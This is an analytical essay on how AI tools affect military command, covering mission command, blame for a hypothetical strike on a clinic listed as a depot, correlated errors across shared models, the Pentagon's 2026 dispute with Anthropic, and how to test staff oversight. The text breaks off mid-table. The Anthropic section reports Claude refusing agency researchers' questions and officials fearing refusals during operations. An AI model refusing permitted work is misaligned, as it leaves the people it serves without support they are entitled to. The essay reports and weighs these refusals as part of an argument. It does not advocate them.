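Most Western armies aspire to mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay in The Defence Horizon Journal, traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussia, where armies had come to cover too much ground too fast for one general to direct. The American strategist John Boyd compared it to a contract in which the subordinate promises to serve the superior's intent and the superior promises wide freedom in how to do it. According to the essay, Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command with much of Ukraine's tactical success early in the Russian invasion.

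If distance was one reason for mission command, a live shared picture weakens that reason. A general can now watch one platoon at one road junction and may be tempted to direct it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, calls such officers "tactical generals". (The OODA loop is a model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act.) The practice long predates AI. In Vietnam, American battalion and brigade commanders circled in helicopters above a single company's firefight and gave its captain orders by radio. In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, called his service "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse". Johnson's main worry is that, as a result, junior officers who have never made a hard decision will have to make one when the enemy jams the radio links.

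The same tools can also strengthen junior officers. In the late 1990s General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small actions could have large political consequences. With a good AI tool, a company commander can get analysis that once required a division's intelligence section, and the Marines now have Maven accounts at every echelon. Johnson doubts that this will go smoothly, because the corporal would have to judge the software's predictions and their political consequences during a fight, and might change a setting in a way that conflicts with a neighboring unit's actions.

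Command may well move both up and down the chain at once. Suppose a division has 30 companies in action. A general who gives each of them ten minutes needs five hours to get through them all, so even with a live picture she can interfere in only a few fights. But if she has her staff write her preferences into the software that advises every company, she influences all 30 continuously. The captains may then have less room to act on their information, even if it is better than ever.

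The Defence Horizon essay recommends alternating between tight control for a large joint attack and more freedom for subordinates as the fighting becomes confused. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide when to loosen control, and a general who can see everything may never feel that the time has come. The essay also cites a French Army observation that some centralising digital tools "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". The observation comes from the army's experience, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

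### A bridge that wasn't in the plan

Wilcox and Metcalf regard AI as a threat to mission command. US Army doctrine separates the art of command, which includes judgement, experience and leadership, from the science of control, which covers procedures and information systems. They accept that AI can help with control, but fear that armies will perfect control while the art of command declines, because mission command depends on trust, shared understanding and initiative, and software that works from past patterns supplies none of these.

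The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay come close to the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as where the enemy reserve is, while judgement determines how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that easier prediction makes judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add that easier prediction also makes good data more valuable, and warn that both good data and judgement may be in short supply in war.

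The division's crossing can test both arguments. A battalion commander reaches the river and finds an intact bridge upstream, which the plan assumed the enemy had destroyed. The software estimates that he has a 60 per cent chance of taking it and holding it until help arrives. The division crosses six hours early if he succeeds, but he loses a company if he fails.

Whether a 60 per cent chance of success justifies attacking depends on how the gain from success compares with the loss from failure. If they matter equally, the commander should attack at any chance above 50 per cent. If the loss matters three times as much, he should attack only above 75 per cent. A 60 per cent chance therefore justifies attacking in the first case but not in the second, so a better model would not settle whether to attack. To that extent, the example supports Goldfarb and Lindsay.

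They also explain who might supply the judgement. If leaders can specify it in advance, one judgement can cover many cases, and power becomes concentrated at the top. If each case has its own complications, people further down the chain of command must judge each one. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses point to a single treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. They expect machines to do best in supply and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Targeting is riskier, because the goal can be clear while the data are poor. Planning needs people and machines together, and strategy mostly needs people.

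Now suppose the division's staff entered the three-to-one ratio last week, when the division had no reserve. A fresh brigade has since arrived, but nobody has changed the setting. The advice on the battalion commander's screen is to wait. He knows that the general wants speed and that the bridge is lightly guarded. Under mission command he would attack and report. With the advice on record and the general watching, he may well ask permission and lose an hour. His judgement would then go unused, as Wilcox and Metcalf fear, even though it is more valuable than ever, as Goldfarb and Lindsay predict.

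AI isn't the only possible cause. A written order against unplanned attacks would have stopped the battalion commander just as well. Software that showed him the 60 per cent figure without a recommendation would have left him better informed and just as free to act. There is also a case for asking the general, which Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge in general terms. If holding the bridge takes troops meant for the other crossing, the battalion commander is changing the whole division's plan.

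The effect on mission command depends on whether a commander can see the ratio and change it. Neither side has measured what happens in a working headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft an order. A drafted order already reflects some weighing of speed against lives, so prediction is harder to separate from judgement than it was in 2020.

### Chinese writing on command

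Since the mid-2010s, official Chinese commentary has complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent or make decisions in combat. An army with such doubts about its officers has a reason to welcome software that does part of their thinking. Johnson describes an article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, which predicts that AI will automate the decision cycle for commanding autonomous weapons, as part of a wider trend towards machines replacing human observation, judgement and action. The article also stresses training and the way people and machines work together.

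Other Chinese writers want more flexibility and local initiative, supported by new technology, according to the Defence Horizon essay. Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether the Chinese army has the technical skill, flexibility and experience to use AI well. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a few articles, and armies often ignore what their officers publish. Where a commander and a political commissar share authority, AI software might also give more power to whichever of them controls its settings.

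### Who knew what before a mistaken strike?

Suppose the division's database lists a warehouse near the southern crossing as an ammunition depot, and the division strikes it. An aid agency has been running a clinic there since the spring, and the strike kills eleven people.

| | What the person knew | What the person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The program hides the date of a database entry unless the user opens it. She had never heard of this warehouse. | Put the date on the main screen. |
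| Data manager | About 300 entries were over two years old. He didn't know which were wrong. | Flag old entries and ask for new images. He couldn't stop a strike. |
| Analyst | The file said "depot", with a score of 0.92. She had three minutes. | Reject the target, or ask for a new image and delay the list. |
| Legal adviser | The file described a depot with no civilians nearby. | Question the file. On the facts he had, the attack was lawful. |
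| Commander | The analyst and the adviser had cleared the target, and the software had passed its tests. | Delay the strike, demand a second source or shorten the list. |

Devitt (2022) argues that a person working in a team with AI is morally to blame only if they understand the situation, are able to intervene and are free to decide. Here the data manager knew about the old entries but could not stop the strike. The commander, who could have stopped it, did not know about them. The analyst could have acted, but her superiors had given her only three minutes.

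Devitt also draws on a declaration that separates five kinds of responsibility: what caused the event, who must answer for it morally, who is legally liable, whose job it was to prevent it, and how trustworthy the person or organisation is. An outdated entry helped cause the strike, and it was the data manager's job to keep entries current, but a court would probably look first at the commander.

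An email from the data manager warning the commander about the 300 entries could have changed how responsibility was divided, because the commander would then have had both the knowledge and the power to act. Devitt calls it reckless to foresee harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent to ignore probable harm. If CNN's sources are right that senior officials had warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab, those officials face the question of whether they were reckless or negligent.

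### The reasonable commander

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions. Courts judge a commander's compliance by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by the result.

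Trabucco and Larsen trace this standard to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. In 1944 he devastated the far north of Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they mostly did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary, though it convicted him of other crimes. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the test more fully in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

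AI makes it harder to say what reasonable use is. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty as the tools improve, which could make some commanders too cautious and lead others to trust the software too much. They also argue that a commander who has reasonable doubts about a system must stop using it at once, even if a higher headquarters has ordered its use. A commander can follow this demanding rule only if she knows enough to have doubts. They therefore recommend that commanders be told how a system was trained and tested and what its risks are. In the warehouse case, the commander knew that the software had passed its tests but not that it could present an old entry as new.

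The standard also applies to one attack at a time. If each of 2,000 strikes has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, a commander may reasonably approve every one of them and should still expect 20 to hit the wrong target. Devitt cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who calls deaths from such errors systemic collateral damage. They result from an army's rules and procedures, but the army tends to treat them as accidents.

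Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel therefore accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people whom the law protects, and so broke the law. The error rate alone does not show this. Human analysts make errors too, and the share of wrong strikes could be lower than the share of wrong names on the list if later checks remove some of them. Their argument about the 20-second checks is stronger, because the law requires feasible precautions, and an army that chooses how many men to attack could attack fewer and spend longer checking each one.

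The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, holds that humans must make legal determinations, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC accepts that officers may use software to inform these determinations. But the law expects officers to assess information from all available sources, so the ICRC thinks relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough.

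It also warns about software that merges several steps. In the older process, one officer confirmed that the warehouse was a depot, another estimated the number of civilians nearby and a third chose the weapon, and any of them might have noticed the clinic. If a program does all three jobs and proposes a strike, a human still approves the attack but has much less to judge it by, and can only decide whether to trust the program. The ICRC wants users to have time to deliberate and a second source to check against. At the warehouse, that source would have had to be independent of the program's database, such as a recent photograph or a telephone call.

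### The moral crumple zone

After a strike like this, investigators may well concentrate on the analyst, whose name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. A light showed the operators that the signal to close a valve had been sent, but not that the valve was still open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

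Devitt expects the same in war, with society punishing operators while the people who build and maintain the systems escape blame. She calls these operators "cooked apples", meaning good people put by an organisation in a position where they cannot make good decisions.

Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who accepts a bad recommendation can also blame the AI. This protects the officer, which is nearly the reverse of Elish's argument. Both could be true at different times. An officer may be able to blame the software in daily work, but after a public disaster an investigator may want to hold a particular person responsible.

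The American record suggests that often nobody takes much blame. After the 2015 attack on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, it punished nobody. Neither strike depended on an AI recommendation, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to an analyst after one that did.

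### Commanders have always answered for their staffs

An experienced officer might find much of this overcomplicated. A general who signs an order with twelve annexes may have read only two, but she answers for errors in any of them, which gives her a good reason to train her staff well. Trabucco and Larsen similarly argue that an Israeli commander could not escape guilt by pointing to the Gospel's recommendation, because people at several levels authorised the target. This view is right about formal responsibility, and adding software to the staff does not excuse the commander.

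A commander answers for the work of both her captains and her software, but she has more control over the captains. She can ask a captain how sure he is, send him for more training or replace him. The captain also has duties of his own, and a court martial can try him if he invents a source. The software's developer works for a company outside the chain of command, and no court can punish a program. So when software replaces three analysts, the division loses three people who might have objected beforehand or answered questions afterwards. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to define who is responsible for what when they design, deploy and use a system, which would at least make someone responsible for the technician's ranking.

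Commanders have also long answered for decisions based on things they could not question, such as maps and artillery firing tables. But gunners have measured how far their shells scatter, and those figures change little from month to month. A narrow image detector that testers have checked in similar terrain and weather is fairly close to a firing table, and a commander can reasonably answer for it in the same way. An AI agent that compiled the warehouse file from sources it chose last night is much less like a firing table. Its error rate may be unknown, and the commander has no captain to ask why the agent never looked for a clinic.

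## What happens when a whole command depends on the same AI system?

In the warehouse example, the commander approved the strike partly because an analyst and a legal adviser had both cleared it. But both had read the same file, so neither caught the mistake in it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be separate. A command that moves most of its work onto one platform creates many more of these shared causes.

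### How much is a second check worth?

Suppose an analyst misses 10 per cent of the errors in target files, and a lawyer who then reads the files also misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, the lawyer misses a tenth of the errors the analyst missed, so 1 per cent get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the lawyer adds nothing and 10 per cent get through.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If m is the share of errors that each person misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

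m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² term is the chance that both checks miss an error if they are independent, and the second term is the added chance from their tendency to miss the same things. With m at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both | Out of 1,000 wrong files | Chance that the lawyer misses an error the analyst missed |
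|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

The analyst and the lawyer each have a 10 per cent miss rate in all three rows. A headquarters that audited them separately would find that same rate every time, and wouldn't know whether 10 or 100 wrong files were getting through.

A shared summary can easily produce a correlation as high as 0.5. Suppose an AI tool condenses fourteen reports about a building into half a page and leaves out a patrol's mention of families sleeping in the basement. The analyst reads the summary to decide whether the building is a command post, and the lawyer reads it to look for civilians. Neither can catch the omission without reading the patrol's report.

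Suppose the summaries hide 5 errors in every 100 this way, so both people miss all five. Each person also misses five of the other 95 through haste or tiredness, but they rarely miss the same ones. About 5.3 errors in 100 then get past both people, more than five times as many as if their checks were independent. Adding more readers of the same summaries would not bring the number below five.

If every headquarters uses the same AI model to summarize reports, any tendency it has to leave out certain information affects all of them at the same time. A captain who writes summaries can also omit a patrol report, but his omissions affect only the division where he is posted.

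The correlation can also be negative. If the lawyer checks most carefully what the analyst tends to skip, fewer than 1 per cent of errors get past both. A good staff tries to arrange its checks this way, and a checking program with its own sources of information could help.

### Normal accidents and practical drift

Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work Vuletić draws on, set out his theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly in response to the Three Mile Island accident. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, often because one part does several jobs. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving people little time to think. Perrow argued that in a system that is both, small ordinary faults will sooner or later combine into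 a serious accident, however careful the operators are. Extra safety devices may not prevent this, because they add parts that can interact.

A traditional staff is complex but fairly loosely coupled. The engineers might finish their bridge estimate on Tuesday and the supply section read it on Wednesday, which leaves a night for someone to notice a mistake. If AI agents pass results to one another within seconds, a mistake in the bridge table can reach the fuel plan, the artillery plan and the brigades' orders before anyone has read it. Perrow's theory predicts that errors will eventually combine to cause a disaster even in a well-run headquarters that works this way, and that commanders will struggle to organise against it. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

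In war, an enemy may also be looking for the combination of failures that would bring the system down. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) applies Perrow's idea to military AI and predicts that the search for such weaknesses will become a permanent part of strategy.

Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, since almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Other researchers found that crews on American aircraft carriers, which are dangerous, crowded and fast, operated for long periods with few serious accidents. The crews trained constantly, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

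Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, gave a different explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were sending the wrong identification code for the area and were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The crew of a radar aircraft had been tracking the helicopters but didn't intervene.

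Snook called the underlying process practical drift. Over nearly three years of mostly quiet patrols, each group had moved away from the written rules towards habits that suited its own work. These habits did little harm as long as the groups rarely depended on one another. When they suddenly had to, each group assumed that the others were still following the rules.

In the division, practical drift might begin when analysts stop filling in a confidence field because it slows them down, so the program enters "high" by default. The lawyers stop opening the source reports because the analysts are supposed to have read them. Both shortcuts work for months. Then a large attack requires 300 approved targets by midnight, and each group relies on a check that the other no longer makes.

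A commander who took Perrow's theory seriously would worry about speed and hidden connections, while one who followed Snook's would look at the uneventful months before an accident, when practice drifts away from written procedure. A common platform could slow that drift by rejecting any file with an empty field. It could also hide the drift, because a default entry looks the same in the records as one that someone thought about.

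### Will AI-assisted plans look alike?

Recent research suggests that asking several models, or several officers who use the same model, does less to help a staff avoid shared blind spots than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, guessing at random among the three wrong ones would produce a match about 33 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

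Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers fell mainly into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving.

People who use these tools can also converge on similar ideas. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments and found that the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were less varied as a group. In one task, inventing a toy from a fan and a brick, nine people separately came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

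None of these studies tested military plans. Planners give a model far more detail than "write a metaphor", and different terrain and orders should lead to different plans. But if the tendency carries over to planning, three courses of action from an AI assistant may be three versions of one idea. If the same model then plays the enemy in the wargame, the wargame may not expose this, because the model may miss the same enemy moves it missed when it wrote the plan.

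Similar plans could also be easier for a real enemy to predict. Suppose a division can attack along any of four routes, and the enemy can properly defend only one. If divisions choose evenly among the routes, the enemy guesses right a quarter of the time. If their AI assistants tend to recommend the same kind of route, and 70 per cent of divisions take it, an enemy who knows this guesses right 70 per cent of the time. The enemy might learn which route the assistants favour just by giving the same commercial model a map of the ground. Feldman and colleagues warned that attackers could download public models and study them for weaknesses, which would probably remain after an armed force adapted the models for its own use. The most capable commercial models can't be downloaded, but anyone with an account can ask them questions.

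However, the enemy wouldn't know the division's strength or its commander's intent, and human planners are often predictable too. Doctrine exists partly to make staffs think alike, so that a brigade that loses its radios can guess what its neighbour will do. Software could make an attack less predictable if a commander asked for ten workable plans and picked one at random, though few commanders would want to justify that choice afterwards.

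### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A command can also lose a system because of a dispute with its supplier. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic has said that in June 2024 it became the first AI company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, on the US government's classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other companies. But as late as April 2026, only one company was authorised for the most highly classified networks.

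In contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It had written these limits into its contract and built safeguards into the model, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The difference matters to a headquarters because a model might refuse a request during an operation, while lawyers can renegotiate a contract beforehand.

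Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that to its knowledge the two exceptions had not held back military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described much broader limits. He told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is hard to reconcile with the use of Claude inside Maven during the Iran campaign, unless he meant different terms from those in dispute.

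On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth immediately barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic but gave his own department up to six months to switch. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes the tension between these orders. Central Command was using Anthropic's Claude when the war with Iran began the next day.

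Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim" in its opening paragraph. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

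The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any AI supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority held that this didn't matter, because the way a company trains a model can constrain operations even if the company doesn't change it after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which Anthropic later resolved. Anthropic had also said that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the dissent read the law as requiring malicious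 intent, and that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so replacing Claude reduces this danger only if the replacement refuses fewer of the requests the military needs to make.

### How long it took to replace Claude

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that he called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave the same statement to the trade publication MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

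The BBC's sources, however, said the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Maven's main functions may have switched while some users kept older tools, or Michael may have overstated the progress. Lauren Kahn, who helped run the experiment with West Point cadets and used to work at the Pentagon, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". Michael's claim in November was also narrower than the October statement, since he said only that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "sort of war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do.

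The change took 220 days from Hegseth's order to the announcement. There is no public evidence that operations suffered. Michael says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find Grok much faster than either, though he is not a neutral judge. The Pentagon's situation was also unusually easy, because it chose when to leave and its supplier kept the service running in the meantime. It would not have a six-month transition after a supplier's bankruptcy or a successful cyberattack.

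On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

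Civilian agencies can become just as dependent. The US health department announced that it would extend its Claude service without competition, saying only Claude could meet its needs, including drafting, summarising and chat. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, said this looked like an admission of dependence, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*.

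Governments can also cut off access to a model. In June, the US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models and lifted them 18 days later. An allied headquarters that had built its planning around either model might have lost it for that period.

### Would eight vendors fail separately?

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most classified networks from one to eight, excluding Anthropic. (A Breaking Defense headline from the time gives seven.) Kane and Chaudhry complain that it didn't add evaluators, infrastructure or lawyers to match. The Pentagon's January strategy also requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. If each of the eight vendors released three models a year, the department would receive a new model about every 15 days. With 30 days to adopt each one, it would usually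 have two to evaluate at once. With a single vendor releasing at the same rate, it would have four months between models.

Using several vendors protects a command against losing any one of them and makes it easier to bargain, but it may not protect against every dispute over terms. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits are close to the ones Anthropic wanted. The contracts may differ in who interprets the limits or how the company enforces them, but the Pentagon could one day have a similar dispute with OpenAI.

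Adding a second vendor helps catch only the mistakes that the vendors don't share. Suppose one model's summaries contain errors in 10 of every 100 target files, and 6 of those 10 are wrong because the database is wrong. A second company's model might catch most of the other four errors, but it reads the same database, so the two models together would still pass on a little over 6 errors per 100 files. Even eight models could not get below 6. At Minab, every vendor's model would have found the school listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

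The vendors' models also reach much of the force through Palantir's Maven, and officers follow the same approval procedure whichever model wrote the draft. If a badly designed screen hides the date of an entry, it will do so for all eight vendors' models. Palantir would also be much harder to replace than Anthropic was, because Maven has taken over from several older systems that staff could once have gone back to.

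Feldman and colleagues called a lack of diversity among models a "predictable single point of failure" and wanted armed forces to develop different models for the same task. They doubted that companies would do this on their own, because the market rewards performance more than survivability. Their paper predates ChatGPT, but Kim and colleagues' finding that the best models tend to make the same mistakes fits their concern.

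### When the system goes down

On 24 July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX, not an attack, took down Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian troops rely on, for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it went down along the entire front and that some combat missions went ahead without video. Starlink isn't an AI system, but an AI platform that relied on it would have failed too.

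Enemies can cause such failures. A system that works 99 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Most headquarters would cope if those hours came at random, but an enemy who can jam the link or break into the servers will try to cause an outage on the morning of an attack.

An outage does more damage if the force has already reduced its staff. Suppose a targeting cell of 100 officers used to process 300 targets a day by hand, or three each. With the AI platform, 20 officers can process the same 300. If it fails, those 20 can process 60 by hand, and probably fewer if some have lost the skill or never learned it. The old cell was expensive and slow, but jamming the link would have reduced its output much less.

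The fallback might be a smaller model on a computer in the command vehicle, a saved copy of the map, or radios and paper. These vary widely in what they can replace. An hour-old map still shows the roads correctly, but the missile launchers on it may have moved. The fallback also has to work without whatever failed. If the computer in the vehicle needs to check passwords with a distant server, jamming the link disables the computer too.

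Jamming often cuts off only part of a force, which is harder to notice than a total failure. If a brigade loses its connection while its division's screens keep working, the division still sees the brigade's last reported position and may mistake it for the current one.

Corrupted data is worse in this respect, because nobody knows to switch to the fallback. Annett and Giordano warn that an adversary could steal or corrupt data and manipulate models, and so disrupt a force without firing at it. If someone altered fifty entries in a shared database, every headquarters would receive the same false picture, and officers who called neighbouring headquarters to check would hear it confirmed. An hourly backup of the database would soon contain the false entries too.

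### What a force would lose by splitting the system

Giving each command its own system also carries risk, because separate systems contributed to two of the worst errors described here. At Minab, an analyst's note about the school never reached the main targeting database. Over northern Iraq, the helicopters and the fighters were on different frequencies. A single platform could have shown the analyst's note beside the target, or the helicopters on the fighters' screens.

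Corrections spread through a common system too. When Palantir added a function that flags inconsistent intelligence, it could add it for every user at once. With ten separate systems, ten contractors would have to write the function, and some commands would wait years for it. Officers who move from Europe to the Pacific also don't have to learn a new program, and testers have time to study the platform properly because there is only one.

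A shared system may be better on average and still have a worse worst case. Suppose ten divisions each have their own system, and in any month each has a 5 per cent chance of working from a badly wrong picture of the enemy. If these failures are independent, about one division goes wrong every two months, and more than three go wrong together only about one month in a thousand. A shared system might cut the chance to 2 per cent. Each division would then be wrong less than half as often, but about once every four years all ten would be wrong in the same month. An army could correct the mistake in peacetime, but during a war it might have no reserve large enough to rescue ten divisions at once.

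## How can an armed force detect and limit these effects?

To find these effects, an army has to compare whole staffs that have used a tool for weeks with similar staffs that don't have it. A test of one division would rarely show that all ten divisions could go wrong in the same month, and a short trial would have ended before the captain stopped reading patrol reports. The exercises described so far fall short of this standard, because the brigade at Fort Polk had no comparison group and the staff college compared two briefings of a few hours each.

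### A six-week trial

Suppose an army runs a trial with eight division staffs of 100 officers each. In the first week, all eight plan the same simulated river crossing without AI, and the organisers use the results to sort them into four evenly matched pairs. A coin toss decides which staff in each pair gets the AI system. For the next five weeks, all eight work through the same scenarios with the same reports, deadlines and number of officers. The staffs without AI keep their ordinary digital maps and databases, because those are what they would realistically use if the army did not adopt AI.

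The organisers run the simulated war, so they know where every enemy battalion is. They also plant errors in the reports that every staff receives and in draft plans and summaries, whether software or a captain wrote them. For example, a database entry wrongly lists a clinic as a depot, or an outpost stops reporting and somebody ought to ask why.

In the fourth week, an hour before an attack, the organisers switch off the AI for 12 hours without warning. If the staffs that had the AI cope worse than they did in the first week, and the four that worked without it don't, the first group has lost something in between, perhaps a skill or only the habit of phoning the engineers. The organisers could use logs of who calls whom and who opens the original reports to help work out which.

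The trial would use 4,800 weeks of officers' time, or about 92 years, and its result could still be due to chance. If AI made no difference, the staffs with it would beat their partners in all four pairs one time in 16. With only two pairs, they would do so one time in four. A trial of this size could find large effects but would probably miss modest ones. It also couldn't show what happens after three years, when the officers who learned to plan by hand have moved on. An army could look for these later effects, using less of officers' time, by repeating the 12-hour outage every year in the same headquarters.

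### Eight measures, of which speed is one

The organisers need to decide before the trial what counts as good performance. Richard and colleagues list eight criteria of effective command and control, and the right-hand column below gives a possible way to measure each one in the trial.

| Criterion | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | The operational picture is accurate, complete and relevant | Compare the staff's map with the true positions |
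| Situational awareness | The commander's understanding is accurate and current | Stop the exercise and ask her where the enemy reserve is |
| Understanding | She interprets the implications correctly | Ask what the reserve's move means for the crossing |
| Shared awareness | Shifts, echelons and partners have a consistent view | Put the same questions to the night shift and a brigade |
| Decision quality | Decisions are appropriate and correct | Have experienced officers grade them without knowing which staff made them |
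| Decision timeliness | Decisions come within the required time | Count the deadlines met |
| Synchronisation | Actions and resources are coordinated | Count clashes, such as trucks arriving before the bridge |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Reliance matches the system's performance, and officers can override it | Count planted errors caught and sound advice rejected |

Most claims about AI in headquarters concern time saved, which bears directly on only one of the eight. Even for that one, the test is whether the decision came in time, not how quickly it was made. If the brigades need their orders by 18:00, a staff that finishes at noon has done better than one that finishes at 17:00 only if somebody uses the extra five hours. If the deadline moves to 14:00, however, only the faster staff meets it, and an adequate plan on time may be worth more than a good one that arrives after the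 attack.

The organisers should also avoid combining the eight results into one score. A staff that scores 9 out of 10 for timeliness and 3 for oversight has the same average as one that scores 6 for both, but a commander would want to know which kind of staff she had.

AI agents add a further difficulty because the same agent can give a different plan each time it runs. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The organisers would therefore first have to run the agent many times on the same problem to learn how much its plans vary by chance.

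### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, which is how often officers reject a recommendation, is easy for headquarters to record but is a poor measure of human oversight. If a system makes two errors in 1,000 recommendations, a careful staff will reject about two of them and a staff that reads nothing will reject none, so their override rates will be almost the same. Organisers can tell the two staffs apart by planting a known number of errors and counting how many each staff catches.

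Suppose three staffs each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 contain planted errors and the other 950 are sound.

| | Rejected | Override rate | Planted errors caught | Detection rate | Sound advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff A | 25 | 2.5% | 20 | 40% | 5 |
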